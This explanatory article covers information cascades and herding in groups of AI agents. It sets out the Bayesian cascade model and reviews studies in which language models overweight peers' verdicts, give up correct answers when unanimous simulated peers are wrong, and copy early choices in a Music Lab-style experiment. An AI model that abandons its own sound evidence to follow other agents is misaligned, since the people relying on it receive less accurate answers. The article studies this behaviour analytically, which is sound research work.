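# Public and private signals in groups of AI agents: overweighting, herding and how to reduce it

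## How a group can ignore what its members know

An AI agent is a language model that receives a task and some information, then makes a choice or takes an action. When several agents work on the same question, each can use two kinds of evidence. A private signal is evidence about the right answer that only one agent sees, such as a document in its own context or the result of a test it ran. A public signal is evidence that all later agents can see, which here mostly means the choices of earlier agents or people. The weight that agents give to public signals affects how much of their private evidence reaches the group's final answer.

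Suppose a company asks five AI agents whether last night's software update caused an outage. The agents work in turn. Each reads a server log that no other agent sees, checks the earlier verdicts on a shared page, and adds its own "yes" or "no". The correct answer is "yes", but the first two logs happen to be misleading, so the first two agents post "no". The third agent's log points to "yes", but the agent follows the two earlier verdicts and posts "no". The fourth and fifth agents also have logs that point to "yes", and they also post "no". The company receives a unanimous wrong answer even though three of the five logs pointed to the right one.

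All five agents may have reasoned well. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how such an outcome can arise among people who use all their evidence correctly. Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In an information cascade, agents' choices no longer depend on their private signals, so later choices add no information. Herding means making the same choice as earlier agents because they made it. Some economists use the word more loosely. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this work, uses "herd" for any case in which everyone acts alike from some point on, whatever the reason.

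### The basic model

The question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before any evidence arrives. Each agent receives one private signal, which points to the right answer with probability q, here 0.7. The signals are independent once the right answer is fixed, so one agent getting a wrong signal doesn't make others more likely to get one. Agents choose in a fixed order and see every earlier choice, but not the signals behind them. Each agent tries only to be right and gains nothing from agreeing with others. When the evidence is exactly tied, an agent follows its own signal.

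Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, takes a simple form here if one works with log-odds. The log-odds of A are the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. They are zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when A is ahead and negative when B is. On this scale independent pieces of evidence add up:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + the contribution of each signal

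With q = 0.7, a signal for A adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds of A, and a signal for B subtracts the same amount. Two signals for A give +1.69, a probability of about 84%. One signal each way gives zero, a probability of 50%.

The first agent has only its own signal and follows it, so observers can infer the signal from its choice. If the first agent chose A and the second agent's signal also favours A, the second agent chooses A. If its signal favours B, the two pieces of evidence cancel, and it chooses B under the tie rule. Either way, the second agent's choice also reveals its signal.

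Suppose the first two agents both chose A, and the third agent's signal favours B. The earlier choices contribute +1.69 and its own signal −0.85, which leaves +0.85 in favour of A, or a 70% chance that A is right, so the third agent chooses A. It would also have chosen A if its signal had favoured A, so its signal doesn't affect its choice. If the first two agents had split, their signals would have cancelled out, and the third agent would have had only its own signal to go on, as the first agent did. Whether an agent's signal affects its choice therefore depends on the lead, which is the number of earlier choices for A minus the number for B.

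| Lead for A among earlier choices | Log-odds of A if own signal favours A | Log-odds of A if own signal favours B | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 | Follows its own signal |
| 1 | +1.69 | 0 | Follows its own signal (tie rule) |
| 2, when a cascade begins | +2.54 | +0.85 | Chooses A either way |

A lead for B works the same way with the signs reversed.

The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A on either signal, so the third choice gives it no new information and the public evidence stays at +1.69. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third and also chooses A whatever its own signal, as does every agent after it. Even after a hundred more choices for A, the public evidence for A is still only what the first two signals provided. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025), which uses the same tie rule,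 states that any cascade in the model lasts forever once it has begun.

The chance that the group locks onto the wrong answer follows from looking at agents in pairs. Both signals in the first pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases the pair splits, the lead returns to zero and the next pair starts afresh. The process stops at the first pair that agrees, and the chance that this pair is wrong is

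0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16

The group therefore settles permanently on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, which matches the 0.84 chance of a correct cascade that Wu and colleagues give for this reliability. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is 0.42 to the fifth power, or a little over 1%. Weaker signals make a wrong cascade much more likely. With q = 0.55, the chance is about 40% by the same calculation.

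A single agent working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others does help each agent, but the gain is small compared with what the group's combined signals could provide. If eleven agents each judged from their own signal alone, a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time, and with a hundred and one agents it would almost never be wrong. In the sequential group, the hundred-and-first agent is right at most 84% of the time, because it is acting on the signals of two others. The order of arrival also matters more than it should. The same four signals produce a cascade on A if they arrive in the order A, A, B, B and a cascade on B if they arrive in the order B, B, A, A.

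The rule for breaking ties substantially affects a cascade model's error rate, so published rates differ with the rule used. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent whose evidence is tied tosses a coin. The second agent may therefore join the first despite a contrary signal, and two matching choices may rest on one signal and a coin toss. By their formula, the chance of a wrong cascade at q = 0.7 is about 25%.

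In a more extreme example from Banerjee, a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Common opinion favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%, and everyone also has a private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels hers, so he follows common opinion and goes to A too. He would have gone there whichever signal he had, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision. All hundred end up at A, although the signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed his own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would the rest. Banerjee calls this harm to later people the herd externality. His formal model differs from the example (it has a continuous range of options,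 and some people have no signal), but the same harm occurs in it.

In the basic model, agents see only which of two options the others chose. A choice doesn't show whether the agent had a strong case, a weak case or a contrary signal that it set aside. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues compares this with a model in which agents also see each other's signals. Those agents also end up acting alike, but they settle on the right answer because every new signal adds to the evidence they share. The review also notes that when agents can choose from a continuous range, for instance by reporting a probability, their choices usually keep responding to their signals and cascades do not form. AI agents that pass on only a verdict or a vote are therefore closer to the basic model than those that exchange reasons or confidence levels.

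Cascades are also fragile, because a thousand agents' agreement can rest on only two signals' worth of evidence. Suppose that after a thousand choices for A, a public report favours B and is no more reliable than one agent's signal. The public evidence for A falls from +1.69 to +0.85. The next agent with a signal for B now faces a tie and follows its signal, and the group begins to learn again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of such reports over a sequence of a thousand people, with q = 0.75 and ties settled by coin toss. With no public reports, the thousandth person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one report per thousand people raised this to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%.

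### Agreement does not prove overweighting

In the basic model, every agent is fully rational and weighs its own signal and the choices of others exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, yet the group still settles on the wrong answer about one time in six. So when AI agents follow an early error, that alone is not evidence that any of them gave the choices of others too much weight. The group lost information, but each agent may have done the best it could with what it saw.

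Agents that reason badly can produce the same record of choices as agents that reason well. *Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025) compares rational observers with naive ones, who treat every earlier choice as if it revealed an independent signal. When all signals are equally reliable, both kinds of observer start a cascade at the same threshold. After that, the rational observer stops updating because further choices carry no information, while the naive observer counts each one as another signal. If signals are right 70% of the time (q = 0.7), then after ten choices of A in a row the rational observer still puts the chance that A is correct at 84%, while the naive observer's log-odds have reached about 8.5, a probability above 99.9%.

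The rational and naive observers both choose A, so their choices alone don't distinguish them. They differ in how confident they are and how they respond to new evidence. One contrary public report is enough to make the rational observer use its own signal again, but it hardly changes the naive observer's confidence. An experiment to detect overweighting therefore has to measure stated confidence, or choices under carefully varied mixtures of private and public evidence, rather than agreement alone.

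### Decision weights

A decision weight expresses how strongly a signal moves an agent's judgement, scaled so that 1 is what Bayes' rule prescribes. In the log-odds sum each contribution gets a multiplier:

log-odds of A = (private weight × private signal) + (public weight × public signals)

The agent in the basic model has both weights equal to 1. Overweighting a signal means giving it more weight than a stated benchmark prescribes, and underweighting means giving it less. The benchmark here is Bayes' rule. Some studies of human subjects use other benchmarks, and the same behaviour can count as overweighting under one benchmark but not another.

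A small change in the public weight can matter more than a large one, because agents choose differently only when the weight crosses certain thresholds. With q still at 0.7 and the private weight at 1, a public weight even slightly above 1 means that the second agent no longer faces a tie when its signal conflicts with the first choice. It follows the first agent, so the cascade starts one step earlier and the whole group depends on a single signal that is wrong 30% of the time. If the public weight is anywhere between 0.5 and 1, agents choose exactly as the rational agent does, since two earlier choices still outweigh one private signal. At a public weight of 0.4, a cascade needs a lead of three instead of two, and the chance that it is wrong falls to about 7%.

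The weight on others' choices that is best for an individual agent can be wrong for the group. Agents that give others less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes make worse choices when they hold out, because they follow their own signal against two others. But their choices reveal their own signals, which helps every later agent. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a similar effect of overconfidence. In the coin-toss version of the model, a second agent that slightly overrates its own signal always follows it instead of tossing a coin, and decisions from the third agent onwards improve on average.

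The weight an agent gives to others' choices also doesn't show why it follows them. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard objected that most investigators had lumped different kinds of social influence together under the word "group". Informational influence is following others because their choices are evidence about the right answer. Normative influence is following them to gain agreement or approval. The cascade model includes only informational influence. An AI agent under normative influence would lean towards the majority more than the evidence could explain.

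*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, a 2025 study of nine AI models, uses weights to look for such a pull. It treats a weight near 1 as a sign of informational influence and excess weight on public signals as a possible sign of normative influence. This is better than asking a model why it agreed, because, as the study points out, an answer that cites Bayesian reasoning may only echo scientific texts in the training data. Still, the weights are only weak evidence of motive. The naive observers of Fedyaeva and colleagues would also put excess weight on public signals because they miscount, even though they have no wish to agree.

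### From urns to AI agents

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the model in an experiment. The experimenters chose one of two urns without showing the subjects which. Subjects took turns publicly predicting which urn it was. Before predicting, each subject privately saw a draw from the urn (the private signal) and heard the earlier predictions (the public signals). The experimenters paid subjects for correct predictions, not for agreeing, which removed one ordinary reason to conform. When the first predictions matched, a rational subject would follow them regardless of their own draw. Such cascades formed in most of the rounds where the pattern of draws allowed them.

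The result showed that cascades happen among real people, but not that Bayesian reasoning produces them. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in their own experiment, reported in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than Bayesian updating did. In the basic model, both rules lead to the same choice for the first two agents and for any later agent whose signal agrees with the majority. They differ only when an agent's own signal opposes a lead of two or more, so even an experiment with many choices can include few that distinguish the rules.

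Later experiments also suggest that people generally give their own information more weight than the theory assumes. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), an experiment on learning from others' guesses, cites a 2010 survey by Weizsäcker that pooled many sequential experiments and found that people follow their private information more often than was best for them. It also cites a 2022 finding that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others have done. A group of AI agents could therefore herd more than a group of people even if the agents gave others' choices no more weight than Bayes' rule justifies.

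Experiments with AI agents keep the structure of the urn task but change the story. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, each model plays a clinician, a lawyer or an investment analyst. The clinician must choose between two initially equally likely diseases, appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis (a disorder of the lower bowel). It learns one symptom that points to the right disease 66.7% of the time, reads the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, human or AI, who are each as reliable as the symptom, and then gives its own diagnosis with a confidence between 50 and 100. The lawyer's signals are right 55% of the time and the analyst's 70%. The prompt states every reliability, so the researchers can compare the model's answer with the Bayesian one. The design isolates one step of the chain, in which a single agent responds to a few verdicts, and the behavior of a whole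 sequence of agents would depend on how such steps combine.

Researchers have since proposed two different views of groups of AI agents. The first is that agents give too much weight to the choices of others, so an early error spreads even when the agents' own evidence should have stopped it. The second is that the main danger is shared error rather than how agents weigh evidence, because agents that read the same sources or are copies of the same model can make the same mistake without any of them following another.

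## The case that AI agents give others' choices too much weight

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), summarising many experiments, reports that a unanimous majority of peers consistently overrides models' initial answers on questions of fact, perception and preference. To show that an agent overweights its peers' answers, an experimenter must also know how far it should have moved. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, in which models play clinicians, lawyers and investment analysts, comes closest to meeting this condition because its prompts state the reliability of every signal.

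### Estimating the weights

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model did each of the three 52-trial tasks three times, for a total of 4,212 answers across all models. The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step before answering.

When the evidence favoured one option, the models nearly always chose it. Even when the margin was narrowest, they chose it in 94% of legal and medical trials and 85% of investment trials. Their confidence also rose as more signals pointed the same way. The models were clearly using the signals as evidence, but these results don't establish whether they gave each kind the right weight.

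The researchers estimated the weights with a regression, which finds the multipliers that make a weighted sum of the signals best match a set of answers. For example, in a medical trial the symptom might point to appendicitis, while a human colleague diagnoses appendicitis and an AI colleague diagnoses diverticulitis. If the model answers "appendicitis" with 65% confidence, its answer on the log-odds scale is ln(0.65/0.35), or +0.62. The same confidence in diverticulitis would be −0.62.

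On the same scale, a source that is right 66.7% of the time contributes ln(0.667/0.333), or 0.69, for or against appendicitis. The regression then treats the answer as a weighted sum:

0.62 = bias + (private weight × 0.69) + (human weight × 0.69) − (AI weight × 0.69) + error

The bias is a tendency to favour appendicitis whatever the evidence. One trial can't determine three weights, but the combination of signals varies across the 52 trials, so the regression can find the weights that leave the smallest errors overall. An agent that followed Bayes' rule would have a bias of zero and a weight of 1 on everything. In this trial, it would report 66.7%.

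*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* gives 1 as the weight an optimal decision-maker would use but doesn't explain how it scales the signals. The scaling used here comes from the human experiments on which the method is based. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) introduced the weighted log-odds sum, and *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) extended it to separate human from AI advisers.

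The models' stated confidence fits this scaling too. In the legal task, a single signal is worth 0.20. When a private signal and one adviser agree, the estimated weights predict confidence of about 62%, and the models' average was 61%. If the researchers had coded every signal as plus or minus one, the same weights would imply confidence above 90%.

The estimates differ sharply between tasks. The last two columns of this table express each weight as the reliability that the models in effect assigned to the source.

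| Task | Stated reliability | Private weight | Public weight | Private signal treated as | Adviser treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 59.7% | 61.3% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67.3% | 64.6% |

By Bayes' rule, the models overweighted a signal only in the legal task. There they gave an adviser nearly twice the weight of an equally reliable private signal, so a typical model would side with a single adviser against its own evidence when it should have been undecided. In the medical task they underweighted both kinds of signal, the private one slightly more. In the investment task they also underweighted both, but gave more weight to the private one.

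Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no measurable difference in any task. However, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) reports that human experts influence models more than other models do.

A comparison with people strengthens the case. Zhong and colleagues gave 60 people recruited online the same kind of medical task, with 52 scenarios, the same two diseases and the same 66.7% reliability. The participants' weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for a human colleague's diagnosis and 0.87 for an AI's. People gave their own evidence too much weight and human advice almost exactly the right weight. The models gave the symptom less than half the weight that people did, and less weight than the advice. If the symptom conflicted with one colleague's diagnosis, an agent with the human weights would follow the symptom, while an agent with the models' weights would very slightly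 favour the diagnosis.

### When the evidence cancels out

A simpler test uses balanced evidence instead of regression. When all signals are equally reliable, the evidence is balanced if one adviser contradicts the agent's private signal, or if two advisers oppose it and a third supports it. An agent that weighs all signals equally should then prefer neither side, so a consistent preference over many such trials suggests unequal weights.

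Schöbel and colleagues used this test on 40 students who judged written versions of the urn task, with signals that were right two times in three. The students followed their own draw in 79.9% of the balanced cases. In a model of their choices where the private and public weights had to add up to 2, public information had a weight of 0.78 and private information 1.22.

The AI models in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* followed their private signal in 40% of balanced legal trials, 54% of medical trials and 61% of investment trials. The legal and investment figures are consistent with the regression weights. In the medical trials, the models followed their private signal slightly more often than the advisers, even though the regression weight on advisers is slightly larger.

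The two measures can disagree because the regression also takes confidence into account. In these medical trials, models chose the side their own symptom supported more often than not, but the average probability they gave it was only 48%, apparently because they were slightly more confident when they went with the advisers. The gap between the medical weights is also statistically fragile, with p-values of 0.037 for human advisers and 0.045 for AI advisers. An ordinary correction for multiple comparisons would raise both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The medical task therefore gives little support to the claim that models prefer others' choices to their own evidence.

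Balanced trials also have a weakness as a test, because an agent that considers the two sides equal must still choose one. It may habitually break ties in one way, such as by siding with the advisers, but stop doing so if the evidence favored either side even slightly. In the legal task, models gave their own side an average probability of 46%, where Bayes' rule gives 50%. Their stated beliefs were therefore only four points from even, while their choices split 60–40.

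### Other explanations for the legal result

In this study, only the legal task supports the claim that AI agents overweight others' choices in the strict sense of a weight above 1. In that task, small errors in stated confidence have large effects on the weight. If a source is right 55% of the time, an agent that sees only that source and reports 60% has a weight of 2 instead of 1. At 70% reliability, a report of 75% raises the weight only to 1.3. The models' average errors were smaller than the 5 points in these examples. Where Bayes' rule gives 55%, 60% and 65%, they reported averages of 56.7%, 61.4% and 68.2%.

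This kind of overconfidence would raise both the private and public weights, so it can't alone explain why the public weight is almost double the private one. A tie-breaking habit could explain part of the gap. The confidence scale starts at 50, so a model that sides with an adviser in a balanced trial and reports 60% contributes 0.41 in the adviser's favour. That equals two signals in the legal task but only about half a signal in the investment task. The same habit would therefore inflate the public weight far more in the legal task.

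The lawyer's signals were always 55% reliable and the analyst's always 70%, so the results can't show whether models deferred to others because the evidence was weak or because the story was a legal one. Evidence from people suggests that the story matters a great deal. When Schöbel and colleagues replaced the urns with a story about patients and colleagues of equal rank, and kept the reliability at two in three, a different group of students followed their own signal in only 57% of balanced cases, compared with almost 80% in the urn version. That is close to the AI models' 54% in the medical task.

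The implied reliabilities in the table suggest another explanation. From the legal to the investment task, the stated reliability rises by 15 points. The implied reliability of the models' own signal rises by 13 points, but that of an adviser rises by only 7. The models may have started with a rough idea of how reliable a professional colleague is and adjusted it too little when the prompt gave a figure. A legal expert who is right only 55% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, which conflicts with most of what has been written about experts. A model that didn't fully believe the figure would overweight weak advisers and underweight strong ones, as these models did, even if it had no tendency to agree for the sake of agreeing.

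*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* interprets the legal result as a shift towards normative influence under uncertainty, though it calls the behaviour "normative-like" and leaves its origin open. The models might be reproducing patterns of groupthink in human text, or training that rewards answers people like may have taught them that agreement is safe. The weights don't establish either explanation, because distrust of the stated reliabilities could produce the same numbers. Zhong and colleagues used a narrower sign of normative influence, the extra weight given to one source over another of equal accuracy. They found it in people, who preferred human advisers to AI ones, but not in the AI models.

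The study also provides little evidence of how widely the legal pattern holds among the nine models. The regression allowed each model its own bias, and the lack of variation in these biases was taken as a sign that the weighting strategy was universal. But a bias is only a constant lean towards, say, acquittal, so all nine models could lack one and still weigh advisers quite differently. In the human study, the regression let the weights vary from person to person, and they varied a lot. The AI models probably differed too, because the share of balanced legal trials in which they followed their own signal averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

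Two changes to the design would remove most of these doubts. The first is to vary reliability within a single story, so that the same lawyer sometimes has 55% signals and sometimes 70% signals, and the second is to estimate separate weights for each model. The advisers were also scripted lines in a prompt, and a model might respond differently to agents it had seen succeed or fail.

### Which peers change an agent's mind

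Other experiments use ordinary test questions without stated reliabilities, so the agent's private evidence is its existing knowledge. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) measured how often GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed its answer after seeing one other agent's answer. The study used six sets of multiple-choice questions, three on facts and three on opinions or social judgement. It measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to each option, rather than by self-reported confidence.

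The peer was fictional, and the researchers chose its answer from the agent's ranking of the options. When the peer gave the agent's first choice, the agent changed its answer 3% of the time. The rate was 48% when the peer gave the agent's second choice, and still 29% when it gave the option the agent thought least likely. The rates varied widely by subject. When the peer gave the second choice, the agent changed its answer on 58% of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but on only 9% in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

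The agent changed its answer most often when it had little confidence in that answer and high "perceived confidence" in the peer. The study uses this term for how plausible the agent found the peer's answer, measured by the probability it gave that answer before hearing from the peer. The term can mislead, because the peer never stated how confident it was.

A Bayesian agent would also change its answer more often on close calls, so frequent changes there are not a sign of overweighting. If it gives 50% to its first choice and 40% to its second, a peer who picks the second is enough to make it switch if that peer is right 56% of the time between those two options. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the peer would have to be right about 95% of the time.

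The changes that followed the least plausible answer are harder to defend, since nothing in the prompt suggested that the peer was especially reliable. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with nine or ten options on average, the agent changed its answer 25% of the time after a single remark of this kind. Following a peer who named the agent's second choice also made answers significantly less accurate on MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. However, that loss reflects the peer's answers as much as the agent's willingness to follow them, because the peer always named an option that the agent had ranked below its first and so was wrong whenever the agent started out right.

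The effect of the order of peers' answers is better evidence that agents depart from Bayes' rule. Cho and colleagues showed the agent several peers, some who shared its answer and some who preferred its second choice, and changed only which group came first. The agent switched its answer more often when it read the disagreeing peers first. The answers carry the same evidence in either order, so the agent must have given the peers the wrong weight in at least one of the two orders, though the result doesn't show which.

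Greater influence didn't always make answers worse. In a test with five agents, all five agreed on the right answer to 29% of MMLU-Pro questions when the researchers combined the conditions that made peers most persuasive, including stated reasons and a graduate degree. Under the least persuasive conditions, they did so on 16%. Much of the gain may come from the stated reasons, which carry evidence that a bare vote lacks.

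### Wrong peers and right peers

If agents made good use of their peers' answers, they should give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested this with four small open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model answered a question, read six simulated peers' answers without reasons, and then answered again. The experiment separates resistance, which is how often an agent keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, from receptivity, which is how often it gives up a wrong answer for a right one.

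When the peers disagreed among themselves, the models gave up a right answer 15.6% of the time. This rose to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The models switched from a wrong answer to the right one 32.7% of the time when the peers were divided, and 51.5% of the time when all six gave the right answer. Unanimity therefore increased harmful changes by about 47 percentage points and useful ones by about 19.

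Part of this asymmetry arises because the comparison condition already favoured the right answer. Three of the divided peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer led each wrong answer by two votes. Unanimous right peers raised that lead to six, a change of four votes, while unanimous wrong peers turned it into a deficit of six, a change of eight. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder for it, which limits how far a bare answer can help.

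The high rate of harmful changes does not by itself show that the models were irrational either. Suppose a question has two options and six independent peers are each right 60% of the time. If all six choose the other option, an agent should keep its own answer only if it was more than 92% sure of it before seeing theirs. The models could not have known that the researchers had scripted the peers to be wrong.

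The questions that the models first got wrong give firmer evidence that they give their peers' answers too much weight. On these questions, the models switched to the right answer 52.7% of the time when all six peers gave it, and to a wrong answer 56.8% of the time when all six gave that. If the models had checked their peers' answers against their own knowledge, they should have accepted the right answer more readily, at least on some questions. Instead, they joined a unanimous group about as readily whether it was right or wrong, and agents that had started with different errors came to share the same one.

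The models' reported confidence also fell by a little under half a point on a ten-point scale after they changed their answers to match a unanimous group. This would be odd if they had treated the six matching answers as strong evidence, though reported confidence is a rough guide to what a model's answers depend on.

Some of the changes came from being asked again rather than from what the peers chose. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed about 44%. Asking models to reason step by step cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when all the peers gave the same wrong answer (both figures include trials in which one peer had a senior job title), but it also made the models less likely to adopt correct answers from peers.

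The averages combine models that behaved in very different ways:

| Model | Gave up a right answer: divided peers | Gave up a right answer: unanimous wrong peers | Took up the right answer: divided peers | Took up the right answer: unanimous right peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
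| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B gave its peers' answers too much weight. When all six peers agreed, it almost always followed them, whether they were right or wrong. Llama-3.1-8B also overweighted its peers, but to a lesser degree. Gemma-2-9B appears to have given its peers too little weight. It kept most of its right answers when all six peers were wrong, but it also kept nearly all of its wrong answers when all six gave the right one. Mistral-7B was unstable even when its peers were divided.

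## What happens when many agents watch one another

In the legal task of *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, models weighted an adviser's verdict at 1.55 and their own evidence at 0.81, although both were right 55% of the time. Each model answered its prompts alone, so the study doesn't show what a group of them would do.

### From weights to group accuracy

Suppose that agents with these weights choose in turn, as in the basic cascade model, and always pick the answer that their weighted sum favours. Each signal in the legal task is worth 0.20 on the log-odds scale. If the first agent chooses A and the second agent's signal favours B, the second agent's weighted sum is

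(1.55 × 0.20) − (0.81 × 0.20) = +0.15

The sum is positive, so the second agent chooses A against its own signal. The third agent sees two choices for A, which outweigh its signal by even more, as they do for every later agent. All the agents repeat the first choice, and the group is right 55% of the time, no more often than one agent working alone.

Agents that weighed the evidence correctly would start copying others one choice later, and their cascade would be right about 60% of the time. A majority vote of nine agents that never saw each other's choices would be right 62% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 such agents would be right about 84% of the time.

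The same calculation for all three tasks gives these results:

| Task | One agent alone | Sequence with the estimated weights | Sequence with correct weights | Vote of nine independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Medical | 67% | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| Investment | 70% | 84% | 84% | 90% |

The loss is largest in the medical task, where the gap between the two weights causes a 13-point loss for the group even though it is small and not statistically robust. The group loses nothing in the investment task, because the models gave an adviser slightly less weight than their own evidence.

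This calculation describes an extreme case, because real agents are noisier. When the evidence in the legal task was balanced, the models still followed their own signal 40% of the time, so a second agent with a contrary signal would often reveal it. The nine models also differed widely, and a mixed group would probably include some that follow their own signal. In the extreme case, the second agent loses nothing by copying, but later agents are worse off, as in Banerjee's restaurant example.

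### The Music Lab experiment with AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran real sequences of agents, hundreds at a time. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people sample and download unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets, or "worlds". Because every world starts with the same songs and no downloads, differences between worlds show how much the outcome depends on who happens to choose first.

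Each AI agent saw a list of 48 song titles and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each song to others. The songs were new, so no model could have learned in training how popular they were. Each agent had a short persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite music genres.

For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. In each of eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order. Eight more worlds of the same size had strong influence, with the titles sorted by that number. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

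Its three main measures compare how recommendations were distributed over the songs. A song's market share, p(i), is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. Divergence measures how far the shares in a world moved from those in the independent world:

divergence = sum over songs of p(i) × ln[p(i) / p_independent(i)]

The result is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The researchers add half a recommendation to every song beforehand so that no share is zero. Divergence grows faster than the shift in shares. If two songs would have equal shares under independent choice, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split gives 0.19. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its divergence is more than nine times as large.

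Unpredictability measures how much worlds with the same model and the same songs differ from each other. The eight worlds at one level of influence form 28 pairs, and for any pair of worlds j and k:

unpredictability = average over songs and pairs of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|

A population can have high divergence and low unpredictability. For example, if the visible counts helped the same few favourites in every world, all eight worlds would diverge from the independent shares in the same direction.

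To measure self-correction, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. For each half they calculated ρ, the rank correlation between the songs' recommendation counts in that half and their counts in the independent world:

self-correction = ρ(later half) − ρ(earlier half)

A positive value means that later agents' recommendations were closer to what agents of that model choose independently.

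Visible counts moved every model away from its independent choices at both levels of influence. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as humans did in the original Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times as much under strong influence. The underlying shifts in market share probably differ by less, for the reason the two-song example shows. Models varied a great deal, and more capable ones generally diverged less. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far.

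In the independent worlds, where agents couldn't see each other's choices, different groups running on the same model agreed almost perfectly about the songs, so unpredictability was close to zero. With weak influence, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. With strong influence, ten were more unpredictable than people and three were slightly less so.

Hashemi and colleagues also tested how strongly the recommendations of the first 30 agents in a world correlated with those of everyone after them. This table compares that correlation with the correlation between a song's popularity under influence and its share in the independent world. The model averages for early agents are calculated from the study's figures.

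| Population | Influence | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation of first 30 with later agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Strong | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Average of 13 models | Weak | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Average of 13 models | Strong | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | Weak | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | Strong | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Weak | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Strong | 0.12 | 1.00 |

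A high figure in the last column doesn't prove herding by itself. Agents that share a model also share many preferences, so early and late agents would agree to some extent even without seeing any counts. Shared preferences could explain much of GPT-5's result, where both correlations are high, but not Gemma 3 4B's result under strong influence. There, later agents almost exactly reproduced the ranking set by the first 30, and that ranking was only weakly related to what the model prefers independently.

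People's choices drifted back towards their independent preferences in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. Their rank correlation with independent choices rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the AI populations, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Some of these populations had less to correct, since models such as GPT-5 never moved far from their independent rankings. The researchers note that the AI populations might have corrected themselves in longer sequences.

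### How far the human comparison holds

Hashemi and colleagues call the human data a qualitative benchmark because the two experiments differ in several ways. People heard songs by unknown bands, while the agents read lyrics. People downloaded songs for themselves and chose how many to sample, while the agents made recommendations and had to pick exactly four. In the weak-influence condition, people saw a grid and the agents saw a list. The researchers say only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause.

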